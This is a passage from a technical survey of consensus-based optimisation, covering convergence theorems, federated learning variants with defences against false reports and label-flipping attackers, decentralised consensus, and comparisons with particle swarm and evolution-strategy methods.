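They assume that f is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as some quadratic. Such a function has only one minimiser, so the theorem does not cover objectives with several minimisers, for which they designed the method. It does show that a narrow kernel slows convergence. For f(x) = x²/2, an agent at x has the target x/(1 + ℓ²), so with ℓ = 0.1 it approaches the minimiser at about 1 per cent of the speed that a single average would give.

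The same formula shows why convexity matters. On the Rastrigin example, the local minimiser at 1.96 is its own target if ℓ is below about 0.39, so agents there stay permanently, even in an infinite group with infinite α. A narrow kernel therefore keeps agents at poor local minimisers as well as good ones.

*A PDE Framework of Consensus-Based Optimization for Objectives with Multiple Global Minimizers* (2024) studies a different variation of the standard method for functions with several minimisers. It proves that the distribution of an infinite group of agents concentrates exponentially fast on the set of minimisers if that set consists of several smooth, bounded, convex pieces.

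### Learners with different data

So far, all agents have evaluated the same f. If agents have different objectives, each can compute its own consensus point by evaluating its own objective at every agent's position. Each agent then uses what others have found only as far as it helps with its own problem.

In federated learning, many users train models together without handing over their data. A single shared model serves them badly if their data differ. In the clustered version of the problem, users belong to groups with similar data, but nobody knows who belongs to which group. Carrillo, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *FedCBO*, treat each user's model as an agent whose position x is the list of the model's parameters. Let f_i(x) be the average error, or loss, of model x on user i's data. User i's consensus point is

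c_i = Σ_j e^(−αf_i(x_j)) x_j / Σ_j e^(−αf_i(x_j)).

A model from another group usually has a high loss on user i's data, so it gets little weight. At α = 10, the value used in the experiments, a model whose loss is 0.46 higher than another's gets 1 per cent of the other's weight. Users therefore find their group without anyone knowing what the groups are or how many there are. Each model also follows the gradient of its own loss, so it keeps improving between exchanges.

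The convergence theorem covers two groups of users with objectives f₁ and f₂, each with its own minimiser. It extends the argument based on the error E by adding the errors of the two infinite groups. For large enough α, the sum shrinks exponentially to any chosen accuracy if

2λ > 2λ_g M + dσ² + dσ_g² M²,

where λ_g is the strength of the gradient step, σ_g the strength of an additional noise proportional to the gradient, and M a bound on how fast the gradients change from point to point. The gradient makes the condition harder to satisfy because, on a non-convex objective, it can lead toward a local minimiser. The pull has to be strong enough to overcome it.

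The result that connects this theorem to finite groups assumes that the losses have bounded gradients and grow at least quadratically far from the origin. No function satisfies both assumptions, since one with a bounded gradient grows at most linearly, so the result does not close the gap between the theorem and finite groups.

The practical algorithm also differs from the theory. In each round, a user trains its model for ten passes over its own data, downloads 200 other models, tests them on that data and computes c_i from them. The user picks half of these models at random at first, falling to a tenth over the rounds, and the rest are those that have done best on its data so far. The algorithm adds no noise. With λ = 10 and a step size h = 0.1, λh is 1, so each user replaces its model with c_i.

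Carrillo and colleagues tested the algorithm on images of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each of 1,200 users had 200 images, all with the same rotation, and trained a small neural network over 100 rounds. The table shows the average accuracy on test images with the user's rotation, over five repetitions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedCBO | 96.51% |
| IFCA, which trains one model per group and is told that there are four | 94.44% |
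| FedAvg, which trains one model for everyone | 85.50% |
| Each user trains alone | 81.27% |

Users learned whose models to download, since the share of models from their own group stayed close to the highest possible. Carrillo and colleagues credit FedCBO's lead over IFCA partly to its weights, because IFCA averages all models in a group equally. However, the comparison did not hold communication equal, since a FedCBO user downloads 200 models a round while IFCA has four to send. FedCBO also relies on users sharing their models honestly, which an attacker would not do.

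### Conflicting goals

One decision-maker can also have several objectives, such as cost and weight. A point is Pareto optimal if no other point improves one objective without making another worse, and usually there are many such points. Borghi, Herty and Pareschi (2022), in *A Consensus-Based Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization and its Mean-Field Description*, look for a whole range of them in a single run. With two positive objectives g₁ and g₂, each agent has its own preference a between 0 and 1 and tries to minimise

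G(x) = max(a g₁(x), (1 − a) g₂(x)).

Each agent's consensus point is the average of all agents' positions, weighted by e^(−αG), where G uses that agent's own a. Every minimiser of G is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other point is better in both objectives, and varying a reaches all such points. A weighted sum of the objectives can miss some of them. The program evaluates g₁ and g₂ once per agent in each round, as in the standard method, and then combines them differently for each preference. The remaining arithmetic grows as N².

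α must be large here, because at α = 0 every agent would move towards the unweighted mean, whatever its preference. The experiments used α = 100,000, so an agent stops moving once its position solves its own problem better than the other agents' positions do.

One test problem on the unit square has the objectives

g₁ = 5(x₁ − 0.1)² + (x₂ − 0.1)² and g₂ = (x₁ − 0.9)² + 5(x₂ − 0.9)².

An agent with a = 1/2 should settle at (0.233, 0.767), where both objectives are about 0.533. Agents that minimise only one objective should go to (0.1, 0.1) or (0.9, 0.9). On average over 1,000 runs, the agents quickly came close to their own solutions and then almost stopped. Using 100 agents worked nearly as well as using 500, because the agents bunched in the middle of the range and covered its ends poorly. The pull never takes agents beyond the group, so only noise can move them out to the ends.

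Borghi and colleagues derived the equation for an infinite group but left the convergence proof to later work. For problems with up to ten dimensions, they also rejected any move that did not improve the agent's own G.

### Games

In a game, each player's cost depends on what the others do. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Fornasier and colleagues list extensions of the method to games and to saddle-point problems, in which one player minimises a function that the other maximises.

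A direct construction gives each of two players a separate group of agents. The consensus point of player 1's group is

c₁ = Σ_j e^(−αf₁(x_j, m₂)) x_j / Σ_j e^(−αf₁(x_j, m₂)),

where the sums run over player 1's agents, f₁ is player 1's cost and m₂ is the mean of player 2's group. For large α, c₁ is player 1's best reply to m₂ among the choices its agents currently represent. If both groups come to rest at best replies to each other, they have found an equilibrium.

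Suppose two firms with no production costs choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's best reply to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is symmetric, so at the equilibrium both produce 4 and earn 16 each. If they instead minimised a single objective, the negative of their joint profit, they could produce 3 each and earn 18 each. That is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 20.25 by switching to 4.5 while the other stays at 3.

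If both groups are infinite and cover all quantities, their means obey

dm₁/dt = −λ(m₁ − (12 − m₂)/2),

and likewise for m₂. The difference between the means shrinks like e^(−λt/2), half as fast as an agent approaches a fixed target. This makes early collapse more likely. Suppose that firm 1's agents start evenly spread between 4 and 8, firm 2's between 0 and 4, and there is no noise. Each group narrows like e^(−λt), so it soon no longer contains the best reply, and the groups stop at 4.5 and 3.5.

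Noise can keep the groups spread out for longer, but the means move away from some equilibria even when the groups cover every choice. Near an equilibrium, player 1's best reply changes by b₁ when player 2's choice rises by one unit, and player 2's best reply changes by b₂ when player 1's choice rises by one unit. The means approach the equilibrium if b₁b₂ is below 1 and move away if it is above 1. Here b₁ and b₂ are both −1/2, so their product is 1/4 and the means approach the equilibrium.

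## Noisy evaluations, false reports and agents that see only their neighbours

Nearly everything so far has assumed that evaluations of f are exact and that one program can read them all. In practice, values of f may come from a simulation with random inputs or from a random sample of data. Some agents may lie about what they found. The agents may run on separate computers, each exchanging messages with only a few others.

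### What errors do to the weights

Suppose each evaluation returns f(x) + e, where e is a fresh normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The agent's exponential weight is then e^(−αf(x)) times e^(−αe). The second factor has mean e^(α²s²/2) and mean square e^(2α²s²), so its variance divided by its squared mean is

e^(α²s²) − 1.

At α = 10, this relative spread is 1.7 for s = 0.1 and about 8,100 for s = 0.3.

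In an infinite group, such errors would not change c, because they multiply the average weight at every point by the same factor, which cancels. In a finite group, they multiply the sampling variance of c by e^(α²s²). To keep c equally accurate at α = 10, the user needs 2.7 times as many agents for s = 0.1 and 8,100 times as many for s = 0.3. A large α gives much more weight to agents whose errors happen to be low. With 100 agents, α = 10 and s = 0.3, the lowest error is typically about −0.75, which multiplies that agent's weight by 1,800.

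The same happens when c is the agent with the lowest reported value. If one agent is at the minimiser of the Rastrigin example and 99 are at the local minimiser 0.98, where f is also 0.98, then with s = 0.3 one of the 99 reports the lowest value in 24 per cent of rounds. This is because the lowest of 99 noisy reports is often well below the true value.

Evaluating each point several times takes much less computation than adding agents. Averaging nine evaluations reduces the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1, so nine times the work replaces a 3,000-fold increase in the number of agents.

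Errors that grow with f are more dangerous. If the standard deviation is a fixed fraction r of f(x), the average weight at x is e^(−αf + α²r²f²/2), which rises with f once f exceeds 1/(αr²). With α = 10 and r = 0.5, an infinite group gives more weight to any point where f is above 0.8 than to the minimiser, where f is 0.

### Tests with noisy evaluations

Bellavia and Malaspina (2024), in *A discrete Consensus-Based Global Optimization Method with Noisy Objective Function*, prove that the agents converge to a common point however wrong the evaluations are, under a condition that involves only the pull, the noise in the agents' movements and N. They also prove that, in each coordinate, errors move c by at most α times the largest error times the range of the group. Since c cannot leave that range, the bound is informative only if α times the largest error is below 1. For 100 agents and s =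 0.1, α must be below about 3.6.

Their convergence theorem involves the same trade-off, since α must be large but the errors must be small compared with 1/α. It also requires some agent to be close to x* at a critical round. Under these conditions, the expected mean squared distance from x* falls below ε within a number of rounds bounded by a multiple of log(1/ε). The tolerable error also shrinks as the group grows, like 1/√N in general and like 1/√log N for normal errors, because a larger group produces more extreme errors.

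In their experiments, they minimised a one-dimensional Rastrigin function with ripples four times as high as in the example here. They used 100 agents, λh = 0.1 and σ√h = 0.0056, just inside the theorem's limit, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The table shows the best of eight candidate values of α.

| Error in f | Best α | Mean distance of c from x* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| s = 0.1 | 10 | 0.0016 |
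| s = 0.5 | 5 | 0.0035 |
| s = 1 | 5 | 0.0073 |
| 25 per cent of f | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50 per cent of f | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The method works better at s = 1 than the formula for a single round suggests. At α = 5, the relative spread of a weight is then about 7 × 10¹⁰, so one agent with a lucky error usually determines c. But the errors are new in every round, and each lucky agent pulls the group only a tenth of the way towards itself, so the errors average out over many rounds.

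The jump between errors of 25 and 50 per cent occurs because negative reported values become much more common. A point far from x* can look better than x* only if its reported value is negative, which requires an error of more than 100 per cent. At 25 per cent, such an error is more than four standard deviations from the mean and occurs about three times in 100,000 evaluations. At 50 per cent, it occurs in 2.3 per cent of evaluations, so about two of 100 agents report negative values in a typical round, and the lowest values tend to come from the worst positions.

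Bellavia and Malaspina chose the best α by measuring the distance from x*, which a user doesn't know, and the best value differed between tests. In three dimensions, with a slower pull and much more movement noise (λh = 0.01 and σ√h = 0.1), α = 1,000 was best for errors up to s = 0.5. These settings violate the theorem's condition, yet the agents agreed in every run. When s = 1, a group of 100 agents reached a median distance of 0.026, compared with 0.048 for 500 agents under the original settings. The mean distance was larger, 0.092 against 0.058, because a few runs ended in a neighbouring valley.

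### One false report

A lying agent can report the same false value every round, whereas random errors change. In the group of four agents at 0.1, 1, 2 and −1.5, the consensus point c was 0.105 for α = 10. If the agent at 2 reports −1 instead of its true value, 4, its report is 1.49 lower than the best honest value. Its weight is then about 3 million times that of the agent at 0.1, and c moves to 2. The same lie moves c from 0.46 to 1.58 at α = 1 and has no effect at α = 0.

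The formula also gives the size of the lie an attacker needs. An attacker among N agents can get 99 per cent of the weight by reporting a value log(99(N − 1))/α below the best honest one. For 1,000 agents and α = 10, that is 1.15. Adding honest agents is a weak defence, since at the same α, ten times as many would increase the required lie by only 0.23. If the attacker stays where it is and keeps reporting the same value, the weighted average pulls all the other agents to its position.

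When all participants can evaluate the same f, any of them can detect a false report by evaluating f once at the claimed position. FedCBO, the federated learning method from the previous section, includes this check because each user tests the downloaded models on its own data. An attacker therefore cannot claim a false loss and has to send a harmful model that scores well in those tests.

### Attackers who send plausible models

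Label-flipping produces such models. The attacker relabels, for example, every 7 in its training data as a 1. The resulting model does well on the other digits, so its average loss on an honest user's data may be only slightly higher than an honest model's. If the difference is 0.05, the model gets 61 per cent of an honest model's weight at α = 10.

A defence needs a second criterion g that exposes the harm, such as the loss on the worst single class. The task then has two levels: among all minimisers of f, find the one with the lowest g. García Trillos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CB2O*, designed a consensus point for problems of this kind:

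1. Evaluate f at every agent and keep only the fraction β with the lowest values.
2. Give each remaining agent the weight e^(−αg).
3. Compute c as the weighted average of these agents, and move the whole group toward it as usual.

With 50 agents and β = 0.25, for instance, 13 agents determine c. The first step uses only the ranking of the values of f, so replacing f with its logarithm changes nothing. The method can also pick one preferred point when f has several minimisers, provided the preference can be written as a function g.

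García Trillos, Akash and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization*, analyse this method with attackers in the group. In their model, a share w of an infinite group is malicious and may move in any way at all, while the rest follow the update rule without knowing who is who. They prove that the honest agents still approach the desired point exponentially fast, to any chosen accuracy ε, if β is small enough and α large enough. The threshold for β shrinks in proportion to the honest share, 1 − w. The threshold for α rises by a multiple of

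log( (w/(1 − w)) · R/√ε )

whenever this is positive, where R is the distance from the desired point beyond which g is sure to grow. If R/√ε is 10, the logarithm is 2.3 when half the group is malicious and 4.5 when nine in ten are.

The guarantee against a malicious majority depends on limits on what the attackers can do. Honest agents know the true f and g at every position, so the theorem does not cover false reports of values. An attacker can influence c only from a point where f is close to its minimum. Its best strategy is to stay at such a point, as far from the desired point as possible but within R. The theorem assumes that g is higher there by a fixed margin. The user therefore needs a criterion that detects the attack, and different attacks may need different criteria.

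In the theorem, step 1 keeps every agent whose f is within a small tolerance of the cut-off, so attackers with slightly better values cannot crowd out honest agents near the desired point. The practical version of the method also drops this tolerance. With 100 agents and β = 0.25, 25 attackers with lower values of f than every honest agent would then take all 25 places, and only attackers would be left to compare on g. Label-flipping attackers may struggle to reach such low values, because wrong labels tend to raise the loss on honest data.

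For federated learning, García Trillos and colleagues combined this consensus point with FedCBO, so that each user filters by its own loss. The resulting method, FedCB²O, also has a new rule for choosing which models to download. They tested it on users in several hidden groups, with label-flipping attackers among them. FedCBO was vulnerable to these attacks, but they report that FedCB²O withstood them.

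### A method without a shared consensus point

The standard method has to collect all positions and weights in every round to compute c, even when the agents' updates run on many processors. *Consensus of Consensus* (Bellavia, Fornasier and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. It divides the agents among U units, such as separate computers, with P agents each. Each unit can communicate only with its neighbours in a fixed network.

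Each unit i keeps two points. The local consensus point c_i is the usual weighted average, computed from the unit's own P agents. The tracking variable t_i is its running estimate of the average of all the local consensus points, and it starts at c_i. One round then goes as follows:

1. Every agent in unit i moves toward t_i by the fraction λh of its distance, and takes a random step in each coordinate in proportion to its distance from c_i.
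2. The unit evaluates f at the new positions and computes a new c_i.
3. It receives the tracking variables of its neighbours and averages them, usually including its own.
4. It adds the change in its own consensus point, new c_i minus old c_i, and the result is the new t_i.

The averaging in step 3 uses a mixing matrix W. The entry W_ij is the weight that unit i gives to unit j's tracking variable, and it is zero if the two are not neighbours. The matrix is symmetric, and each row adds up to 1. In a ring, for example, each unit could give a weight of one half to its own variable and one quarter to each of its two neighbours' variables.

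Step 4 keeps the tracking variables up to date. Averaging with such a matrix doesn't change their mean, and step 4 shifts that mean by the change in the mean of the local consensus points. The two means therefore stay equal, although no unit computes either. Without step 4, the tracking variables would settle on the average of the initial consensus points and would not reflect anything the agents found later.

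García Trillos and colleagues also call FedCBO decentralised because its users exchange models directly, but Bellavia and colleagues class it as a method with a central server. A FedCBO user may download models from anyone, while a unit here needs contact with only two or three others.

### How the network slows agreement

If the network is connected and

σ√h < λh / (4√log(√2 P)),

all agents and all tracking variables converge to one common point with probability 1. As in earlier agreement theorems, f plays no part, so the result also holds for noisy evaluations. For P = 20, λ = 1 and h = 0.05, the condition requires σ < 0.031.

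The speed depends on whichever is slower, the contraction of each local group or the spread of information through the network. The spread of information depends on the eigenvalues of W. The largest is always 1, and the closer the second largest is to 1, the more slowly the differences between units die out. The table uses their formula with λh = 0.05 to show how many rounds the network needs to reduce these differences tenfold. In the star, the outer units communicate only with the central one.

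| Units | All connected | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 42 | 95 | 196 |
| 50 | 42 | 240 | 1,230 |
| 100 | 42 | 480 | 4,900 |

With eight agents, the pull towards the weighted average limits the speed of convergence, and the type of network makes no difference. In a large ring, doubling the number of agents quadruples the convergence time.

Slow agreement did not visibly worsen results in the experiments. On a 20-dimensional Rastrigin function, all the connected networks performed about equally well for the same number of units, and all did better than units that did not communicate. Units that disagree for longer may also search for longer, as with random batches. On the Ackley function, the units could communicate only once in about 30 rounds without getting worse results, but longer intervals made the results sharply worse. On the Rastrigin function, results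 began to worsen at shorter intervals.

The agents may not approach agreement smoothly. With little noise, each local group shrinks quickly to a point. This point and the group's tracking variable then move toward each other, repeatedly overshooting and swapping sides while the whole pattern shrinks. The range of all agents together therefore rises and falls during such a run, so a temporary increase is not a sign of failure.

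### The assumption that some agent comes close to x*

The second theorem shows that, for a large enough α, the expected mean squared distance from the minimiser x* falls below any chosen ε within a known number of rounds. It requires that, in every round up to then, at least one agent is in a small ball around x* with very high probability. For 160 agents and typical constants, the chance that the ball is empty must be at most about 1.5 in 10 million.

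This assumption contains much of the conclusion. Late in the run the agents are close together, so if one is near x*, all of them are. Bellavia and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is then unsurprising.

They verify the assumption only for a simplified process in which x* itself replaces every consensus point and tracking variable. The agents then no longer interact, and each approaches x* on its own. Even so, the number of agents required grows exponentially with d. Verifying the assumption for the real method would require showing that c is close to x*, but the proof uses the assumption to show this. They call this "a circular argument that we cannot break".

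### Equal votes for unequal groups

Every local consensus point counts equally in the overall average, whatever its value of f. The exponential weights pick out the best agent within a unit, but they don't compare one unit with another. Suppose one unit has agents at 0.1 and 1, and another has agents at 2 and −1.5. At α = 10, their local consensus points are 0.105 and 2, where f is 0.54 and 4. If the units give each other equal shares, their tracking variables move toward 1.05, which is in the wrong valley. Pooling the four agents gives a consensus point of 0.105.

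The proof deals with this by bounding the distance between the equal average and the pooled consensus point. Both lie within the range of the whole group, and that range shrinks exponentially, so their difference vanishes. But the difference vanishes only because the agents have gathered, and by then they may have followed the equal average to the wrong place. The assumption about the ball around x* rules this out. In the experiments, the problem probably shows up on the Katsuura function, which has 10^d local minimisers in the search region. Bellavia and colleagues suggest that averaging the tracking variables hurts performance there, and they offer no remedy.

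One remedy would be for each unit to track two quantities, the sum of its weights and the weighted sum of its positions. Dividing the second by the first recovers the pooled consensus point once the network has mixed, and this adds only one number to each message. But it would also restore the influence of false reports. If the agent at 2 falsely reports a value of −1, the pooled point jumps from 0.105 to 2, while the equal average stays at 1.05. Equal averaging limits the harm from a false report, but not from a unit that sends false tracking variables, because that unit can send any point. The theorems assume that every unit follows the rules.

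### Experiments in up to 1,000 dimensions

The main benchmark used six functions in 100 dimensions. Each function had 20 runs of up to 20,000 rounds, with the minimiser shifted at random in every run. α started at 0.0001 and rose by 5 per cent a round to 10⁹. If a group collapsed or stopped improving, the program scattered it again with extra noise. The table shows the median gap between the final value of f and its minimum, for 160 agents in one group and for the same number split among eight units in a ring. In the noisy runs, each evaluation had a normally distributed error with s = 0.1.

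| Function | One group, exact | Eight units, exact | One group, noisy | Eight units, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 0.99 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| Ackley | 0.00000004 | 0.026 | 5.3 | 0.31 |
| Alpine | 0.00000003 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 0.22 |
| Styblinski–Tang | 0.00002 | 0.067 | 3.8 | 0.13 |
| Lunacek | 0.000002 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Katsuura | 0.00005 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

One group does better on every function when the values are exact, but with noise the eight units do better on all but Katsuura. The schedule for α helps to explain this, because α passes 10, where αs = 1, after 236 rounds and reaches 10⁹ after 614. For most of the run, c is therefore just the position of the agent with the lowest noisy value. The eight units average eight such positions, which reduces the effect of any one misleadingly low value. A schedule that stopped at a lower α might have helped the single group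 as much, but the experiment did not test this. The single group also had stronger movement noise in the exact runs (σ = 5 against 3), so the split was not the only difference.

The eight units did better with noisy values than with exact ones on the Rastrigin and Lunacek functions. The changing errors may keep the groups moving and delay their collapse.

The lowest value recorded in a noisy run is likely to be a lucky error. Bellavia and colleagues therefore evaluated each candidate answer five more times and returned the one with the lowest median. In a further test with heavy-tailed errors (a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled by 0.1), eight units of 20 agents each did at least as well as eight units of 160 each on all six functions. The largest of 160 such errors is typically almost three times the largest of 20, so bigger groups are more exposed to extreme errors.

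Eight units of 160 agents each succeeded in 95 per cent of the exact Rastrigin runs, compared with 25 per cent for a single group of 160, where success meant a gap below 0.0001. In 1,000 dimensions, the eight units reduced the median gap from 1,200 to 93 on Rastrigin, from 3,700 to 0.0024 on Styblinski–Tang and from 980 to 97 on Lunacek. A Rastrigin gap of 93 would result if about 93 of the 1,000 coordinates were one valley off. In these comparisons, the eight units together made eight times as many evaluations per round as the single group. All the benchmark runs also fell far outside the conditions of the agreement theorem. They used σ = 3 and h = 0.02, which with 20 agents per unit is about 155 times the noise the theorem permits.

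The last test trained a small neural network with 7,870 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 units of 50 agents each. Every evaluation used a random batch of 64 images, and the figures are the best of five repeats. The units reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 85.4 per cent for a single group of 50 agents. With batches of 512, the accuracies were 91.8 and 89.1 per cent. The smaller gap suggests that part of the units' advantage came from using more data per round.

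In the federated version, each unit had its own twentieth of the images, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 90.2 per cent. The images were split at random, so all units had similar data and nearly the same objective. Users with different kinds of data, for whom FedCBO was designed, would be a harder test. Bellavia and colleagues call the method privacy-respecting by design because units share neither data nor gradients. But units share tracking variables, which are lists of model parameters, and no theorem limits what someone could infer about the data from them.

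## How the method compares with other swarm and population methods

Several well-known population methods differ from consensus-based optimisation in only one or two features, such as giving each agent a velocity or a memory, or keeping the group's spread fixed.

### Particle swarm optimisation

In particle swarm optimisation, each agent has a velocity v and feels a pull toward p, the best point it has visited itself, and g, the best point anyone in the group has visited. One round is

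v ← ωv + a₁r₁(p − x) + a₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

- ω is the inertia, the share of its old velocity that an agent keeps. It lies between 0 and 1.
- a₁ and a₂ set the strength of the two pulls.
- r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers, usually uniform between 0 and 1.

The random factors act as the noise. A uniform number between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/√12. With a₂ = 2, the pull toward g has a mean equal to the distance to g and a standard deviation of about 0.58 times that distance. This corresponds to λ = 1 and σ = 1/√3 in consensus-based optimisation with h = 1. The noise vanishes at g, as it does at c in the consensus method.

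An agent's velocity can keep it moving even where the pulls are zero. Suppose an agent reaches the local minimiser 1.96 of the Rastrigin example with velocity −1.1, and p and g are also at 1.96. With ω = 0.7 it moves to 1.19, where f is 3.0 instead of 3.92. Under the standard consensus update, an agent at c would stay there.

Grassi and Pareschi turned the swarm into an equation of motion and replaced g with the consensus point. Without the memory p, it reads

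dx = v dt,

ω dv = −(1 − ω)v dt − λ(x − c) dt + σ(x − c) dB,

with separate noise in each coordinate. The term (1 − ω)v is friction. As ω goes to 0, the left side of the second line disappears and the friction term becomes v dt, which is dx. What remains is

dx = −λ(x − c) dt + σ(x − c) dB,

the equation of consensus-based optimisation with anisotropic noise. Cipriani, Huang and Qiu (2021), in *Zero-Inertia Limit*, proved that this limit holds for an infinite group over any fixed period, and extended the result to swarms with memory. An agent forgets its old velocity over a time of about ω/(1 − ω), which is 0.11 at ω = 0.1 and 0.01 at ω = 0.01. The proof assumes that f is bounded, so it does not cover the Rastrigin function on the whole line.

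If c stays fixed, we can calculate what inertia does. With λ = 1 and no noise, an agent released from rest approaches c without overshooting as long as ω is below 0.17. At ω = 0.7, an agent released at distance 1 swings through c and gets 0.56 away on the other side. Inertia therefore removes the barrier that a fixed c forms for consensus agents in one dimension. In return, the agents tolerate less noise. Their mean squared distance from c shrinks only if

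2λ(1 − ω) > σ²,

so with λ = 1 the limit on σ falls from 1.41 without inertia to 0.77 at ω = 0.7.

Memory can also help. In a one-dimensional test on the Ackley function, Grassi and Pareschi found that agents reached the global minimiser sooner when they followed their personal bests as well as the group's consensus point. Part of the gain may come simply from adding a second pull.

### What is proved for swarms with velocity

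Particle swarms have been used for much longer than consensus-based optimisation but have weaker guarantees. The basic version can stop at a point that is not even a local minimiser. A repaired version, guaranteed convergence particle swarm optimisation, provably reaches local minimisers. Its inventors also suggested adding agents that jump at random. Huang, Qiu and Riedl (2022) report in *On the Global Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization Methods* that these agents eventually find the global minimiser, but take as long as examining every location would.

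Huang and colleagues proved global convergence for the version of particle swarm optimisation with a consensus point. Their argument resembles the first proof for consensus-based optimisation, which tracks the agents' spread, but they show that a combination of the spread and the mean squared velocity shrinks. They include velocity because the pull towards the consensus point changes an agent's position only through its velocity. The theorem covers infinite swarms with or without memory, but the guarantee for finitely many agents holds only without memory.

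Like the first proof for the consensus method, this one needs a start that is concentrated and not too far from the answer. It also restricts the parameters. Without noise and memory, and with λ = 1, one of its conditions is

ω/(1 − ω)² < M₀/16,

where M₀ is the average weight of the starting agents relative to an agent at x*. Since M₀ is at most 1, ω must be below 0.056. With λ = 1 and σ = 1/√3, the values that match the usual random factors, no starting distribution satisfies the condition. The theorem thus covers swarms that move almost like consensus agents, rather than the swarms people usually run. Huang and colleagues grant that their requirement on the start may look local, but say that practical applications generally meet it.

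*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Second-Order Consensus-Based Optimization* (Ha, Hoffmann and Kim, 2026) proves that a group of N agents with velocities stays close to the infinite group for all time, with a mean squared error of at most a constant divided by N. The objective has to be bounded, and the constant grows quickly with α. The theorem doesn't establish where the group ends up. For the consensus method without velocity, by contrast, later proofs dropped the requirement that the group start near x*.

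### Consensus hopping

Evolution strategies are population methods that create new candidates by adding random changes to the current best guess. Consensus hopping is one of the simplest. It keeps only a centre μ and a fixed standard deviation s, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw N points from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s in every coordinate.
2. Evaluate f at each point and compute the weighted average c, with weights e^(−αf).
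3. Replace μ with c.

Consensus hopping follows from the update with constant noise by setting λh = 1, which removes the old position and leaves x ← c + δ√h z. It is also the limit of consensus freezing for large steps, with s² = δ²/(2λ). In evolution strategy terms, one parent produces N offspring, and their weighted average becomes the next parent.

Robotics engineers have used the same algorithm since 2017 under the name model predictive path integral control (MPPI). In MPPI, x is a list of future motor commands, and f is the penalty they incur in a simulator. The robot executes the beginning of the plan, and the program then improves the rest from the new situation.

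Agents in consensus-based optimisation keep their positions from one step to the next, so the group can have an irregular shape and can contract. Consensus hopping instead draws new samples at each step from a normal distribution that is always round and equally wide. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) lies between the two. It also samples from a normal distribution, but stretches and shrinks it along directions in which earlier samples did well.

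### Whether hopping is a local method

Many researchers regard MPPI and CMA-ES as local methods. Sun, Jordana and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-based Optimization (CBO)*, give the usual reason, which is that the update is a gradient step in disguise. Define the smoothed objective

F(μ) = −(1/α) log(average of e^(−αf(x)) over the cloud around μ).

Differentiating with respect to μ gives

c = μ − αs²∇F(μ),

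so each hop is a step of gradient descent on F with step size αs². Gradient descent on F can get stuck if F has local minima of its own.

In 2026, Fornasier and colleagues nevertheless proved that hopping converges globally. From any starting point, and for all sufficiently large α, the centre approaches a limit exponentially fast, and this limit tends to x* as α grows. The objective must be continuous, have a single global minimiser and grow quadratically far from it, but it may have any number of local minima. Earlier convergence proofs for evolution strategies mostly gave no rates. Massimo Fornasier co-wrote both papers, which describe different regimes and so do not contradict each other.

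The Rastrigin example shows how both can be right. Suppose the cloud starts at the local minimiser 1.96 with s = 0.1. At α = 10, the centre stays near 1.96 even with infinitely many samples, because the weights cannot make up for the rarity of distant samples. At α = 1,000, the weights are strong enough to move an infinite cloud to within 0.002 of the global minimiser in one hop. But a finite cloud needs a sample below about 1.24, which is 7.2 standard deviations from the centre. With 1,000 samples a round, that happens about once in three billion rounds.

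A wider cloud changes this. With s = 0.71, about one sample in 270 lands so close to 0 that its value is lower than any in the other valleys. For a very large α, 1,000 samples give a 97 per cent chance of reaching the right valley in a single hop. This width is practical in one dimension, but in many dimensions it leaves almost no samples in any particular valley. Hopping shares this weakness with the other constant-noise methods.

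For finitely many samples, the error has the same kind of bound as in consensus freezing, but whether a version holds for unlimited time is still an open question. The theorem covers only a fixed, round cloud of samples, so it does not extend to CMA-ES, whose cloud changes shape.

### Agents that carry mass

Lu, Tadmor and Zenginoglu (2022), in *Swarm-Based Gradient Descent Method for Non-Convex Optimization*, use a group in another way. Their agents follow the gradient, and nothing pulls them toward a common point. Each agent has a mass, initially 1/N, and in every round it loses a share

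η = (f(x) − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

of that mass to the agent with the lowest value. Here f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest values in the current group. The worst agent has η = 1, so it loses everything and drops out.

For the four agents at 0.1, 1, 2 and −1.5 used earlier, the masses after one transfer are 0.65, 0.23, 0.12 and 0. Each remaining agent then moves downhill, and its mass determines how far. The program first tries a large step size h and shortens it until

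f(new x) ≤ f(x) − θ · (relative mass) · h|∇f(x)|²,

where the relative mass is the agent's mass divided by the largest mass in the group, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. Take an agent at 2, where the slope is 4, with θ = 0.2 and h = 0.25. If it is the heaviest, the step must lower f by at least 0.8. With a tenth of that mass, a reduction of 0.08 is enough. Light agents can therefore accept long steps that carry them over humps, while heavy ones refine the best points found so far. This particular step goes from 2 to 1, past the hump at 1.53, and lowers f by 3, so both agents could take it.

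Mass and exponential weights both favour low values, but they behave differently:

- η does not change if one multiplies f by a positive constant, so there is no counterpart of α to adjust to the scale of f.
- Mass builds up over the rounds, whereas an exponential weight depends only on the agents' current values.
- A single very bad agent affects η for everyone. If f at −1.5 were 1,000, the agent at 2 would lose only 0.4 per cent of its mass in that round instead of 52 per cent. Exponential weights would hardly change.
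- Mass controls step sizes, while exponential weights determine a target. Agents with mass can end up in different valleys, although the program merges any that come very close together.

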